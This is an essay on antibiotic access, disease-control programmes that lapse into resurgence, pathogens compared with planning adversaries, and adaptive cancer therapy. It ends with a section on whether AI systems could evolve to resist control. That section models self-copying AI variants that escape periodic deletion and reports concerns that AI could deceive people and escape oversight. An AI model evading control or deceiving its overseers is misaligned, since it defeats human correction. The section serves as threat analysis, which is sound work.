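Many people die because they cannot get an antibiotic at all, and critics argue that policies aimed at cutting use neglect them. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* supports this view. It estimates that better care for severe infections and better access to antibiotics could prevent 92 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, while new drugs against Gram-negative bacteria could prevent 11.1 million. The two figures measure different things. The 92 million is more than twice the number of deaths that the study attributes to resistance, so it must include many people with infections that existing drugs could cure. Still, the larger figure is the one that matters to someone deciding where to spend money to save lives.

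Lack of access affects resistant infections too. GARDP researchers estimated that eight countries, including India, Brazil and South Africa, had about 1.5 million carbapenem-resistant Gram-negative infections in 2019, and that only 6.9% of the patients received an appropriate antibiotic.

Defenders of stewardship reply that it was never meant to withhold drugs from people who need them, and that resistance itself reduces access. When a cheap pill stops working, a rich hospital can switch to an expensive injection, but a village clinic often can't. Both points are right, but neither justifies applying Europe's target of a 20% cut in consumption everywhere. That cut makes sense where doctors prescribe antibiotics for colds, but where children die of untreated pneumonia, use of first-choice antibiotics should rise. WHO's groups allow for this better than total consumption does, and the UN's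 2024 declaration sets a worldwide goal of 70% for the Access share rather than a cut in total use.

Saving lives now sometimes conflicts with preserving drugs for later. In the MORDOR trial, Jeremy Keenan and colleagues (2018) gave young children in Niger, Malawi and Tanzania a dose of azithromycin twice a year, whether or not they were ill. Deaths fell from 16.5 to 14.6 per 1,000 children a year, so treating about 530 children for a year prevented one death. Resistance to azithromycin and related drugs also rose. In 2020 WHO advised countries to consider the treatment only for babies under a year old, in places where child mortality is very high, and to monitor resistance. A larger trial in Niger, published in 2024, found that treating all children under five reduced deaths by 14%, while treating only babies had no clear benefit.

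## What happens when long-term management is cut back?

Keeping an endemic disease at a low level takes continuous work, but governments and donors are often tempted to stop paying for it once there are few cases. They have done so with tuberculosis, malaria and, most recently, HIV.

### Tuberculosis in New York

Curing tuberculosis takes at least six months of combination therapy, although most patients feel better within weeks. Much of a tuberculosis programme's work is therefore finding patients and making sure they finish their drugs. The US government ended its funding for this work in 1972, as *Treatment of Active Tuberculosis in Chicago, 2008-2011* recounts, and New York City cut its health services during a fiscal crisis in 1975. The number of tuberculosis clinics in the city fell from 24 to 8. Reported cases kept falling until 1978, so the cuts seemed harmless at first.

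Brudney and Dobkin (1991), in *Resurgent tuberculosis in New York City*, followed 224 patients admitted to a large public hospital in 1988. The hospital discharged 178 of them on treatment, and 89% of those lost contact before finishing it. Within a year, 48 were back in hospital with active disease. Forty of these left on treatment again, and at least 35 of them lost contact again.

Cases in the city nearly tripled between 1978 and 1992, when they peaked at 3,811, according to *Control of tuberculosis in large cities in developed countries*. Many of the new cases were also much harder to treat. In CDC's *TB Notes* (2000), Paula Fujiwara and Thomas Frieden, who each directed the city's programme in the 1990s, describe a survey from 1991. It found that 19% of samples resisted both isoniazid and rifampin, the two most important drugs, compared with 3% nationwide. Half the patients had taken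 tuberculosis drugs before, and a third of those had multidrug-resistant strains.

Interrupted treatment had helped to create these strains, which then spread in hospitals. *Could a tuberculosis epidemic occur in London* (Hayward and Coker, 2000) attributes the rapid rise in multidrug resistance mainly to transmission among hospital patients with HIV. Among patients who had never taken the drugs, the share whose bacteria resisted at least one drug also rose, from 10% in the early 1980s to 23% in 1991.

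Officials recognized the need for action in 1987, but the city had no clear plan until 1992. Fujiwara and Frieden report that experts' repeated warnings had no effect. When asked about the yearly rise in cases, one long-time employee said, "We thought that's just the way it was."

The recovery centred on directly observed therapy, in which a health worker watches the patient take the drugs. Enrolment grew from fewer than 100 patients to nearly 1,300. Clinics opened in the evenings and on Saturdays, hospitals built isolation rooms, and the programme's director personally reviewed every patient's treatment. Cases fell by 21% in two years and by 59% between 1992 and 1998. Multidrug-resistant cases fell faster, from 441 to 38.

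New York reduced resistance by making sure that patients took more of their drugs, whereas doctors in Finland and Sweden had tried to reduce it by prescribing less. Pennings suggests that resistant cases may have fallen faster than others because they were concentrated in hospitals, shelters and the city's jail, where infection control had improved.

The cuts were one of several causes of the epidemic. *Essential Components of a Public Health Tuberculosis Prevention, Control, and Elimination Program* also lists HIV, immigration and poor infection control among the reasons US tuberculosis rates rose by 14% between 1989 and 1992. The recovery is better evidence that the programme mattered, because cases began to fall while HIV was still widespread and before combination therapy for HIV existed. *Tuberculosis in New York City* (Frieden, Fujiwara and colleagues, 1995) also found that cases fell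 most among people likely to have been infected recently, such as homeless people and those with HIV. Cases rose among elderly and foreign-born people, whose illness usually comes from an infection many years earlier. Better treatment would produce this pattern, since it prevents new infections but does not remove infections people already have.

By 1995 the tuberculosis epidemic had cost more than $1 billion. In *The impact of New York City's 1975 fiscal crisis*, Freudenberg, Fahs and colleagues (2006) estimate that the city saved $10 billion during the crisis, and that controlling its later epidemics of tuberculosis, HIV and homicide cost more than $59 billion. The $59 billion overstates the cost of the cuts because HIV would have reached New York anyway. A fairer comparison would set the cost of the tuberculosis epidemic against the savings on tuberculosis control alone, which were a small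 part of the $10 billion.

### Malaria resurgences

In *Malaria resurgence* (2012), Cohen, Smith and colleagues searched the medical literature for cases in which malaria rose again after a control programme had reduced it. They found 75, in 61 countries, between the 1930s and the 2000s. Published accounts attributed 68 of the 75 (91%) at least partly to a weakened programme, and about half to a shortage of money. They attributed 44 to conditions that help malaria spread, such as migration or new irrigation, and 24 to resistance to drugs or insecticides. Many resurgences had several suggested causes.

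| Place | Before control | Low point | After control weakened | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sri Lanka | 2.8 million cases (1946) | 17 cases (1963) | 538,000 cases (1969) | Spraying stopped |
| India | About 100 million cases a year (early 1900s) | About 100,000 cases (1965) | 6 million cases (1976) | US supplies of the insecticide DDT ended |
| Zanzibar | 76% of people infected (1957) | Below 5% (1967) | 54% on the main island (1973) | The president halted spraying |
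| Garki, Nigeria | About 50% of people infected | Below 5% | About 50% | A pilot project ended |

Spraying houses reduces the number of mosquitoes that live long enough to pass malaria on, but it does not change the climate, the breeding sites or the quality of housing. When spraying stops, the reproduction number rises again and infections return towards their old level. In Thailand, donors appear to have withdrawn because malaria had become rare. In Swaziland, the programme shrank from 36 staff to 7 after officials stopped seeing malaria as a public health problem, and epidemics with thousands of cases followed.

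The 91% is the share of resurgences that followed a weakened programme. It doesn't measure how often weakening a programme leads to a resurgence, because Cohen and colleagues looked only for resurgences and could not count the programmes that weakened without one. If 70 programmes had weakened and 68 resurgences followed, the risk would be about 97%, but if 300 had weakened, it would be about 23%.

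The explanations are also less well supported than the 91% figure implies. Only 45 of the 273 suggested causes (16%) came with a detailed analysis, and 27 of those 45 concerned weakened programmes. It is easy to find fault with a programme after a resurgence, and other changes, such as war, often happened at the same time. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems, and add that an author's interests or employer may affect which causes they blame.

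Planned stops are more convincing evidence that ending control causes malaria to return. In Garki and several other places, malaria returned after a pilot project ended on schedule, so rising malaria cannot have caused the project to end. *Resurgent and delayed malaria* describes even stronger evidence from Uganda, where malaria rose quickly after spraying ended and came back under control when spraying resumed.

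Insecticide resistance was a less common explanation for malaria's return than weak programmes, but it can weaken a programme by making it harder to afford, even when a good replacement exists. DDT was among the cheapest insecticides, so when mosquitoes became resistant to it, programmes had to buy more expensive ones. In Nicaragua, resistance coincided with a shortage of funds in 1960, and malaria returned to its original level.

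### The HIV funding cuts of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025 the US government froze foreign aid for 90 days, including aid through PEPFAR, which was supporting HIV treatment for 20.6 million people. A waiver in February allowed some life-saving services to resume, but many were slow to restart. The United Kingdom, France, Germany and the Netherlands also announced aid cuts. Together with the United States, these countries provide more than 90% of international HIV funding.

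Researchers quickly modelled the consequences. The first four rows of the table cover 2025 to 2030, and the last runs to 2029. The figures in brackets are the models' uncertainty ranges.

| Scenario | Extra infections | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Seven African countries, funding resumes after 4 weeks (Hontelez and colleagues) | 35,000 (19,000–50,000) | 21,000 (15,000–28,000) |
| The same countries, 90-day freeze with near-total collapse of treatment (Hontelez and colleagues) | 103,000 (81,000–126,000) | 74,000 (63,000–89,000) |
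| All poorer countries, aid falls by 24% but PEPFAR support continues (Burnet Institute) | 0.07–1.73 million | 5,000–61,000 |
| All poorer countries, aid falls by 24% and PEPFAR support ends (Burnet Institute) | 4.43–10.75 million | 0.77–2.93 million |
| PEPFAR programmes end permanently (UNAIDS) | 6.6–8.7 million | 4.2–6.3 million |

The estimates differ so much mainly because the modellers assumed different cuts. In *The impact of the PEPFAR funding freeze on HIV deaths and infections*, Hontelez, Goymann and colleagues (2025) assumed that funding would return in full after the freeze and that patients would then take an average of six months to restart treatment. In the near-total collapse scenario, 90% of patients in five of the countries would lose their drugs, with smaller shares in Kenya and South Africa. The ranges reflect uncertainty about how HIV spreads and how many people take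 up treatment, but not about whether 90% is realistic.

The Burnet Institute, an Australian research centre, modelled 26 countries and extrapolated to the rest. Its press release led with the highest figure, 10.75 million infections, although the low end of the range for the same scenario was less than half that. The lowest UNAIDS estimate of deaths is well above the Burnet Institute's highest for a broadly similar scenario.

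PEPFAR continues but has not fully recovered. Its budget was due to fall from $4 billion to $2.9 billion in 2025, and Congress voted down a further cut of $400 million, according to aidsmap's *US funding cuts cause immediate drops in numbers testing* (2025). The most alarming projections remain untested because they assumed a permanent shutdown, which has not happened.

*Impact of US government funding freezes on the HIV response* (Brazier, Duda and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2025 survey of HIV clinics and programmes. Of the 76 that replied, from 32 countries, 47% reported disrupted HIV services, and only 14% of those had fully resolved the problems. About 22% had run short of HIV drugs, and a third had stopped tracing patients who missed appointments. Disruption was more common in countries with PEPFAR support (52%) than in those without it (11%). The clinics belonged to a research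 network and may not be typical.

By the end of 2025, HIV treatment had largely held up, and the number of people receiving it was still growing, but prevention had declined. About 446,000 fewer people received preventive drugs (PrEP) in 2025 than in 2024, according to Global Issues. PrEP use fell by 59% among sex workers and by 58% among people who inject drugs, but by only 17% among gay and bisexual men. Male circumcisions, which reduce men's risk of catching HIV from women, fell by 53% in priority countries.

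The PrEP figure is uncertain. Early UNAIDS data in June 2026 showed a drop of 1.2 million people across 62 countries (*Global aid funding cuts drive sharp drop in HIV prevention, says UNAIDS*, The Straits Times, 2026). The later figure may cover a different set of countries or include corrections.

The loss of PrEP is hard to see in the global total of new infections. If the 446,000 people each had a 2.4% annual risk of catching HIV, as in the PURPOSE 1 trial, and PrEP would have protected them completely, losing it would cause about 10,700 extra infections a year. With an annual risk of 0.2%, it would cause about 900. The world had about 1.2 million new infections in 2025, so even the higher number would add less than 1%, well within the uncertainty of the global estimate. The fall in new infections that year does not show that the cuts were harmless.

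Losing treatment would do much more damage, and some of the services it depends on are weakening. Fewer people are being tested or starting treatment, and tests for advanced HIV disease fell by 35% across six countries. Less testing also makes an epidemic look smaller, because undiagnosed infections do not appear in clinic records. Reduced COVID-19 surveillance caused the same problem.

### The proposal to close UNAIDS

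The UN was also short of money. In September 2025 the Secretary-General proposed closing UNAIDS, which coordinates the global response to HIV and tracks its progress, by the end of 2026. The UNAIDS board rejected the proposal in October 2026 and decided to turn the organization into a smaller "hub", according to *UNAIDS Board Rejects ‘Sunsetting’, Opting Instead For Transformation* (Cullinan, 2026).

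The hub would keep four tasks: leadership and advocacy, coordination, data and targets, and support for communities. The ten UN agencies and the World Bank that already sponsor UNAIDS would take over its technical work, and national institutions would gradually take over its work within countries. The board has asked for a costed plan. The vote saved UNAIDS, but the organization had already lost capacity by cutting its staff from 608 to 294.

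Supporters of closing or shrinking UNAIDS can argue that one disease no longer needs its own UN programme. Ordinary clinics can now provide most HIV treatment, and governments that pay for it themselves are less exposed to US government decisions. Brazier and colleagues think the cuts may eventually lead to stronger national programmes and better links with other health services.

Opponents fear that without UNAIDS nobody would hold governments to their HIV targets, and that people at high risk would lose one of their few allies. Many countries treat sex workers and people who inject drugs as criminals, and the community groups that reach them have lost much of their funding. In one study, more than 80% of the groups surveyed were working at less than half their capacity by the end of 2025. Foreign donors pay for all reported HIV prevention in Zambia.

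Closing UNAIDS would save little compared with what the HIV response needs. Its secretariat has a budget of $85.1 million for 2026, about 2% of the $4.3 billion funding gap in low- and middle-income countries. Moving treatment into national health systems makes sense where governments can pay for it, but the case for moving prevention is much weaker when it serves people whom those governments prosecute.

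### The cycle of panic and neglect

Public health experts often describe a cycle of panic and neglect. An outbreak frightens people into funding a programme, cases fall, and the money goes elsewhere until the disease returns. *The U-shaped Curve of Concern*, an editorial published alongside Brudney and Dobkin's study, named this pattern during the New York epidemic. Cohen and colleagues call the underlying problem "out of sight, out of mind". A successful programme removes the visible reason to pay for it, because voters and ministers see the few remaining cases but not the many it prevents.

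Delay makes the problem worse. Sri Lanka had 150 malaria cases in 1964, the year it began to withdraw spraying, and 538,000 five years later. If cases had grown by the same factor each year, they would have increased about fivefold annually:

150 → 770 → 4,000 → 20,000 → 105,000 → 538,000

A minister reviewing the decision after two years would have seen about 4,000 cases in a country that once had 2.8 million, and might reasonably have called the decision a success. In New York, the peak came 17 years after the fiscal crisis. In Hontelez and colleagues' model, HIV deaths peak sooner, but still about a year after a 90-day freeze begins. The politicians who make a cut may therefore have left office before its full effects appear.

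If a pathogen becomes resistant to a drug during a funding cut, the harm can continue after the funding returns. Patients with multidrug-resistant tuberculosis in the 1990s, for example, needed longer and more toxic treatment. A programme that keeps handing out drugs but stops following up patients can breed more resistance than one that closes entirely, because irregular treatment repeatedly favours resistant strains. HIV programmes face this risk now. In Brazier and colleagues' survey, 29% of clinics had disruptions to the support that helps patients take their pills, and 14% had disruptions to resistance testing. There is no evidence yet that the cuts have increased HIV drug resistance, but the loss of testing would make an increase harder to detect.

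The cycle can also restart after a recovery. Chicago considered closing its tuberculosis clinics in 2011, when cases there reached a historic low. In New York, Treatment Action Group (2018) calculated that funding per tuberculosis case had fallen from $54,850 in 2007, adjusted for inflation, to $23,980. The group was lobbying for a larger budget, and spending per case is an imperfect measure of a programme's strength. But cases had also fallen, so total funding must have fallen even faster.

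### What has kept programmes going?

Success does not always lead to neglect. Cohen and colleagues cite a study that found later resurgences in only four of 50 programmes that had eliminated malaria, mostly in the 1950s and 1960s. Taiwan had no resurgence, even though it had relied on foreign donors and malaria could easily have spread there again. National income does not explain why these successes lasted, because countries now trying to eliminate malaria have almost the same average income as the successful ones had in the 1960s. Elimination itself may help, since a country with no local transmission mainly has to find and treat imported cases. Economic development can also permanently reduce malaria's ability to spread.

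Childhood vaccination has survived even though most parents in rich countries have never seen diphtheria. It faces the same pressures as malaria control, and some parents refuse vaccines for diseases they no longer fear. But there are new children to vaccinate every year, and governments pay for this from regular budgets instead of emergency grants. WHO's influenza network has lasted since 1952, probably in part because influenza returns every winter and people remember why the network exists.

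HIV treatment survived the cuts of 2025 better than prevention. The US waiver gave treatment priority, but it may also have helped that more than 32 million people know they need the drugs, and many would notice within weeks if the supply stopped. People who avoid infection because of PrEP, by contrast, usually never find out that they would otherwise have caught HIV.

Donor grants with a fixed end date have a poor record, especially when they pay for more than the country can afford afterwards. In the Kenyan highlands, WHO supported three rounds of spraying that almost eliminated malaria, then handed the cost to the local government in 1957. Another round would have cost as much as the district's entire health budget, so spraying stopped, and malaria had risen sharply by 1959. Cohen and colleagues recommend running malaria control like vaccination, as routine work that governments plan and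 fund for the long term even when there are few cases.

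## How does an evolving pathogen differ from an opponent that plans?

Malaria returned to Sri Lanka after spraying stopped, but the parasite had not anticipated this or prepared for it. An army driven out of a valley might also return once the garrison left, but it could plan its return by watching the garrison, guessing when the garrison's funding would run out, and saving its strength until then.

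Earthquakes don't respond to defences, but pathogens and strategic opponents do. A pathogen adapts by selection, and only after a defence is in use. A strategic opponent, such as an enemy general or a terrorist group, anticipates the defender's moves and can plan around a defence before it is in use.

### What selection cannot do

Selection favours whatever reproduces best under present conditions, even when a temporary loss would lead to a later gain. Suppose a microbe needs two mutations to escape a drug, and either one alone slows its growth by 10% per generation. A planner would accept slower growth to reach the second mutation. Selection instead removes the single mutants, cutting their numbers relative to the rest to about 12% of the starting level in 20 generations (0.9²⁰). A large population may still produce both mutations together, but only by chance.

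A resistant variant cannot hold back until it is common enough to overwhelm a health service. It spreads as soon as conditions allow, even if a laboratory detects it while it is still rare. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe an attacker who strikes only when the chance of success reaches some threshold. The higher the threshold, the longer the attacker waits and the more often the attack succeeds, so a long quiet period is weak evidence of safety against such an attacker.

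A planner can also study a defence before meeting it. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B has a 60% chance. A successful attack would kill a million people, but the defender can cut the deaths to 100,000 for one plan or to 200,000 for both. If the attacker can't find out in advance whether B will work, defending against B looks best, since the attacker should prefer it. If the attacker can find out, there is a 40% chance of learning that B will fail and switching to A. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, while splitting the defence saves 576,000.

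Unlike an opponent that plans, a pathogen does not research countermeasures in advance. WHO announces the strains for the next influenza vaccine months ahead, but the announcement does not affect how the virus evolves. Some bacteria could destroy penicillin before the drug was on sale, but only because of past mutation and selection, including selection by antibiotics that other microbes make.

Deterrence and bargaining only work on an opponent that can compare the consequences of its options. Keohane and Zeckhauser argue in *The Ecology of Terror Defense* that threats of retaliation can no longer be the main way to contain enemies who are terrorists. Even so, Brown and Cox point out that a terrorist group may abandon an attack it expects to fail, so publishing credible evidence of strong defences can prevent attacks. Such evidence cannot deter a virus, and doctors cannot bargain with one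 by offering to withhold a drug in return for milder illness.

### Behaviour that looks planned

Selection can produce behaviour that resembles waiting or deceit. After a child recovers from chickenpox, the virus stays dormant in nerve cells. It can reappear decades later as shingles, and children born in the meantime can catch chickenpox from it. This lets the virus persist in communities too small to sustain a continuous chain of infection. Dormancy evolved without foresight, though it resembles a plan to outlast one generation and infect the next. Viruses that happened to go dormant left more descendants than those that did not.

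Mimicry evolves in the same way. Group A streptococci have a coat of hyaluronic acid, which is also found in human tissue. The coat helps them avoid attack by the immune system. The bacteria neither intend to deceive the immune system nor know what it recognizes.

Some bacteria even hold back until they are numerous. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, which infects wounds and lungs, releases signal molecules and makes more of certain toxins once the signal builds up. This rule evolved because it worked in earlier hosts, and a bacterium cannot revise it when circumstances change. If a drug blocked the signal, an opponent that plans could notice the interference and attack anyway, but the bacteria would keep holding back however numerous they became, until a mutant with a different rule appeared.

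### Cancer treatment as a game

Tumour cells evolve within one patient, responding to drugs by selection much as pathogens do. *Optimizing Cancer Treatment Using Game Theory* (Staňková, Brown and colleagues, 2018) describes treatment as a game in which the physician has the advantage of being the only player who can anticipate. The physician also has the advantage of moving first, because cancer cells cannot adapt to a drug before they are exposed to it.

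Standard treatment for cancer that has spread wastes both advantages. Doctors usually give the highest dose the patient can tolerate and change drugs only when the tumour grows again. Because each cycle repeats the last, cells that adapt to one are also adapting to the next. Staňková and colleagues compare this to a dog that runs straight at a squirrel and ends up following it to a tree, whereas a coyote runs to the tree first.

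A toy model shows what anticipation can be worth. Let the dose *m* and the tumour's resistance *u* each range from 0 to 1, with

effect of treatment = m × (1 − u)

Suppose resistance eventually evolves to match the dose, so that u = m. A physician who takes the current resistance as given always gains by raising the dose, so the dose rises to 1, resistance rises to match, and the effect falls to zero. A physician who anticipates this instead maximizes m × (1 − m), which gives a dose of one-half and a lasting effect of 0.25. Game theorists call the full-dose outcome a Nash equilibrium, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The half-dose outcome is a Stackelberg equilibrium, a term from the study of games with a leader and a follower.

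*Stackelberg evolutionary game theory* (Stein, Salvioli and colleagues, 2023) develops the mathematics for fisheries, pests and cancer, and suggests extending it to antibiotic resistance and COVID-19. In its cancer example, a physician who anticipates evolution uses a lower dose, and the tumour ends up less resistant. But this advantage disappears when the physician's objective counts only tumour size and side effects, not resistance. How much anticipation helps therefore depends on details that a general theory cannot supply.

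Physicians have already used the idea to treat cancer. Some prostate cancers survive hormone-blocking drugs by making many more receptors for male hormones. In bipolar androgen therapy, doctors give the patient those hormones. This favours cells with normal numbers of receptors, which are vulnerable to hormone-blocking drugs again.

To lead well, the physician has to know which resistant cells are present and how fast they will spread. Stein and colleagues concede that current technology cannot measure this well enough. One remedy is to probe the tumour with short courses of different drugs. In a simulation by Staňková and colleagues, hormone-blocking treatment halves the level of a tumour marker in one patient, and a second drug, abiraterone, reduces it by 30%. In another patient the falls are 40% and 50%, which reveals a much larger group of cells that have to be treated with the second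 drug. A tumour's response can be hard to interpret, but unlike a strategic opponent who recognized the test, a tumour cannot fake its response.

### Trials of adaptive therapy

Adaptive therapy, which aims to contain a tumour instead of eradicating it, is the best-tested use of these ideas. The first trial began in 2015 at Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, in men whose prostate cancer had spread and no longer responded to standard hormone treatment. They took abiraterone until PSA, a protein in the blood that tracks the amount of cancer, had fallen by half. They then stopped until PSA returned to its starting level, and repeated the cycle.

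*Bringing evolutionary cancer therapy to the clinic* (2025) reports that the cancer took a median of 27 months to progress, compared with 16.5 months under standard care, and that the men used 47% of the standard amount of drug. A later analysis put the times to progression at 33.5 and 14.3 months. These are large differences, but the later analysis compared only 17 men on adaptive therapy with 16 who had chosen continuous treatment, and the groups may have differed in other ways that affected how quickly their cancer progressed.

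A randomized trial called ANZadapt should give a more reliable answer. The plan was to recruit 84 men in Australia and New Zealand and assign them to adaptive or continuous treatment with abiraterone or a similar drug. ANZUP's *ANZadapt* page lists the trial as in follow-up and gives no results yet.

Treatment breaks alone may not be enough. Earlier prostate cancer trials gave every patient the same schedule of breaks from hormone treatment, and *Systems biology successes and areas for opportunity in prostate cancer* (2025) reports little or no difference in how the cancer progressed. Supporters of adaptive therapy reply that a fixed schedule cannot respond to an individual tumour. That is plausible, but the earlier trials also used different drugs and mostly treated earlier stages of the disease, so comparing them with adaptive therapy does not isolate the effect of adapting the schedule.

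Evidence from other cancers is mixed. *Adaptive therapy and its challenges* (Wu, Strobl and Scott, 2026) cites the IMPROVE trial in colorectal cancer, published in 2025, as showing that treatment breaks can extend survival and reduce side effects. *Adaptive Therapy Exploits Fitness Deficits in Chemotherapy-Resistant Ovarian Cancer* (Hockings, Lakatos and colleagues, 2025) found in laboratory work that adjusting the carboplatin dose made treatment more effective, because the resistant cells were less fit. But *Density dependence and evolvability limit adaptive therapy in non-small cell lung cancer* (2026) reports limits to the approach in mice.

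Wu and colleagues explain that adaptive therapy should work only if resistant cells are already present and impossible to eliminate, since otherwise a high dose might cure the patient. Sensitive cells must also compete with resistant ones, and the drug must not push sensitive cells into a lasting drug-tolerant state. Doctors also need a frequent measure of the tumour, which PSA provides for prostate cancer. Two melanoma trials are testing whether tumour DNA in the blood can do the same. Some patients find it hard to stop treatment while they still have cancer.

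ANZadapt could find no benefit even if tumours cannot plan, because physicians may predict tumours too poorly to exploit their advantage, or competition between the cells may be too weak.

### Defending against chance, selection and strategy

*Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) finds that a defender with limited resources should concentrate them where they prevent the most expected harm if the threat is random, but should spread them to reduce the damage at the most vulnerable sites if the threat is a strategic opponent. Neither solution matches the common practice of dividing resources in proportion to risk.

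Suppose a defender has one unit of defence to divide between two sites, A and B. A strike on either site causes a loss of 100 × (1 − defence at that site). A chance strike hits A 80% of the time and B 20%, while a planner looks at the defences and strikes the weaker site.

| Defence at A | Defence at B | Average loss to chance | Loss to a planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 | 100 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 32 | 80 |
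| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |

Putting everything on A is the best choice if the threat is chance, but the worst if it is a planner. An even split limits the loss to 50 in either case, but if the threat is only chance, the average loss is 30 higher than with everything on A.

A pathogen starts out like chance and gradually comes to resemble the planner. Imagine that 80% of infections come from a variant that attacks A and 20% from one that attacks B, and that the defence stays at 0.8 and 0.2. In the first round the loss is 32, as with chance. But only a fifth of the A variant gets through, compared with four-fifths of the B variant, so the two are equally common in the next round. If the total number of infections stays the same and each variant's share depends on how much of it got through, the losses in successive rounds are

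32 → 50 → 68 → 76 → … → 80

The loss approaches 80, the same as against the planner, even though no opponent has studied the defences. Something similar happened with pneumococcus, when serotypes outside the vaccine replaced those it covered.

A defender can exploit the delay by tracking the variants and always putting 0.8 of the defence against the more common one. The defender then loses 32 and 50 in alternate rounds, or 41 on average, which is better than the even split. Against a planner who strikes after seeing each new arrangement, a defender using the same policy loses 80 every time. Surveillance followed by a quick response, as with influenza vaccines, therefore works much better against an opponent that cannot look ahead.

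### Can experts put probabilities on an intelligent attacker?

Bioterrorism analysts have argued about whether to treat an attack more like an earthquake or more like a move in a game. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security ranked 28 biological agents by the risk that terrorists would release them. Experts estimated the probability of each step in an attack, such as choosing a target and obtaining the pathogen, much as engineers estimate the chance that parts of a nuclear reactor will fail.

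In 2008 a committee of the National Research Council advised the department not to use the assessment. One fault it found was that the experts had assigned probabilities to terrorists' decisions as if they were random events. Terrorists observe defences and look for weaknesses, so the committee wanted analysts to calculate an attacker's likely choice from the attacker's goals and options instead of assuming a probability. In the two-site example, 80% is a sensible probability for a strike on A until the defender protects A and the planner switches to B.

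In *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), committee members Parnell, Borio and colleagues illustrate the problem with the attacks of 11 September 2001. They argue that experts would have given small probabilities to the choice of target and weapon, and that multiplying these together would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument benefits from hindsight, because most plots that look unlikely never happen. A stronger objection is that an attacker may react to the estimates. Brown and Cox imagine a terrorist who sees the defender's ranking of five possible attacks by likelihood. The terrorist avoids the bottom two because they would probably fail and the top two because the defender is probably ready for them, so the attacks ranked most likely never happen.

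The committee proposed several alternatives. One, described in the chapter *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, is a three-step model. The defender invests in defences, the attacker sees them and chooses the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever is in place. The model searches for the investments that minimise the damage from the worst attack. The committee also recommended exercises in which people play the terrorists. These are a fairly cheap way to find overlooked weaknesses, but they do not show how to divide a budget.

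Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the use of expert probabilities. They argued that every probability depends on what the analyst currently knows, and that terrorism is no different from natural hazards in this respect. Brown and Cox replied that the attacker acts on different information, which the defender may not have.

Critics object that game models assume too much rationality and knowledge. Real attackers may misjudge a defence, copy an earlier attack or disagree about their aims, and they may not know what the defender knows. Planning for the worst case partly answers this, because an attacker who makes mistakes or pursues some other goal will usually do less damage than the model allows for. But it can lead to larger losses than necessary when attackers are predictable. If terrorists struck A 80% of the time out of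 habit, an even split would lose 50 on average instead of 20. Planning this way also cannot protect against an attack that nobody thought to include in the model.

*An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* explains a compromise called adversarial risk analysis, which drops the assumption that both sides know each other's goals and options. The defender models how the attacker might decide and assigns probabilities to what the attacker may want and believe. Those probabilities still come largely from expert judgement. Brown and Cox cite research in which experts did slightly worse than random guessing at predicting the actions of political leaders and combatants. They cite it to criticize the department's method, but the finding should also caution anyone who has to guess an attacker's goals.

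## Is an evolving pathogen a useful model for an AI system that resists control?

A pathogen resists control because the variants that survive treatment leave the most descendants. AI systems could come to resist control in the same way if many copies were reproducing and people kept deleting the ones they found. But a single AI system that understood what its operators were trying to do might also plan around them without evolving. Experience with disease applies much more directly to evolving copies than to a system that plans.

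### Could AI systems evolve?

In the biologist Richard Lewontin's standard account, natural selection happens wherever individuals differ, some leave more offspring than others, and offspring resemble their parents. These conditions do not require DNA, and computer programs can meet them. In Tierra, a simulation from the early 1990s, small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Nobody gave them any other goal, yet parasites evolved, followed by parasites of the parasites.

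In *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution* (2026), the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels argue that AI systems able to evolve in this sense may soon appear. They distinguish "breeder" settings, in which people decide what counts as success and which systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" settings, in which the systems that copy themselves best become more common without anyone choosing them. Tierra was a small, closed ecosystem. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a recent research project, is closer to breeding. It picks a coding program from an archive, has a language model write a changed version, and tests the result on programming problems.

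The warning in the paper rests on a comparison with antibiotics. Unless control of evolving AI is completely effective, it will favour the systems best able to get around it. Imagine that self-copying AI programs have spread across many computers. A monthly search deletes 90% of the ordinary ones, but only half of a rare variant that is harder to find. With every search, the variant becomes five times as common relative to the rest. If it starts as one program in a thousand, its share over the next five months is

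0.1% → 0.5% → 2.4% → 11% → 38% → 76%

In *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the researchers conclude that human control over AI reproduction has to be absolute. That is a sensible aim, but the argument doesn't show that anything less must fail, because a variant can become a larger share of the population while its numbers fall. If the surviving programs quadruple between monthly searches, the number of ordinary programs still falls by 60% a month, while the number of variant programs doubles. If the survivors increase by only half, the variant's numbers also fall, by a quarter a month, and it eventually dies out. Smallpox vaccination missed many people but still eradicated the virus, because it kept the reproduction number below 1 for long enough.

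Control therefore has to be strong enough against the variant that is hardest to find, but that level of control may be well short of perfect. Nobody knows how fast escaped AI programs would multiply. A computer can copy a file in minutes, but a large model also needs scarce and expensive hardware to run on.

Müller and colleagues give two reasons why AI could be harder to control than farm animals or bacteria. Breeders have mostly selected cattle for traits such as milk yield, which do not help a cow escape, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which might help a system deceive people and escape from them. AI could also evolve much faster than living things, because it can pass on what it has learned and redesign itself instead of relying on random beneficial mutations.

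The biologist Rob Brooks compares this second ability to the way bacteria pick up resistance genes from other species. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI*, he describes the researchers' suggestion that a language model could identify the abilities it needed to survive, then find code that supplied them. Bacteria acquire genes by accident and selection keeps the useful ones, but a system that searched for the code it needed would be planning.

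*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) uses one mathematical model to compare Darwinian evolution, evolution in which offspring inherit learned improvements, and evolution in which an AI system directs its own changes. Faster adaptation has a drawback for developers, because a system with a mistaken objective may reach the wrong behaviour sooner.

### Domesticated or feral?

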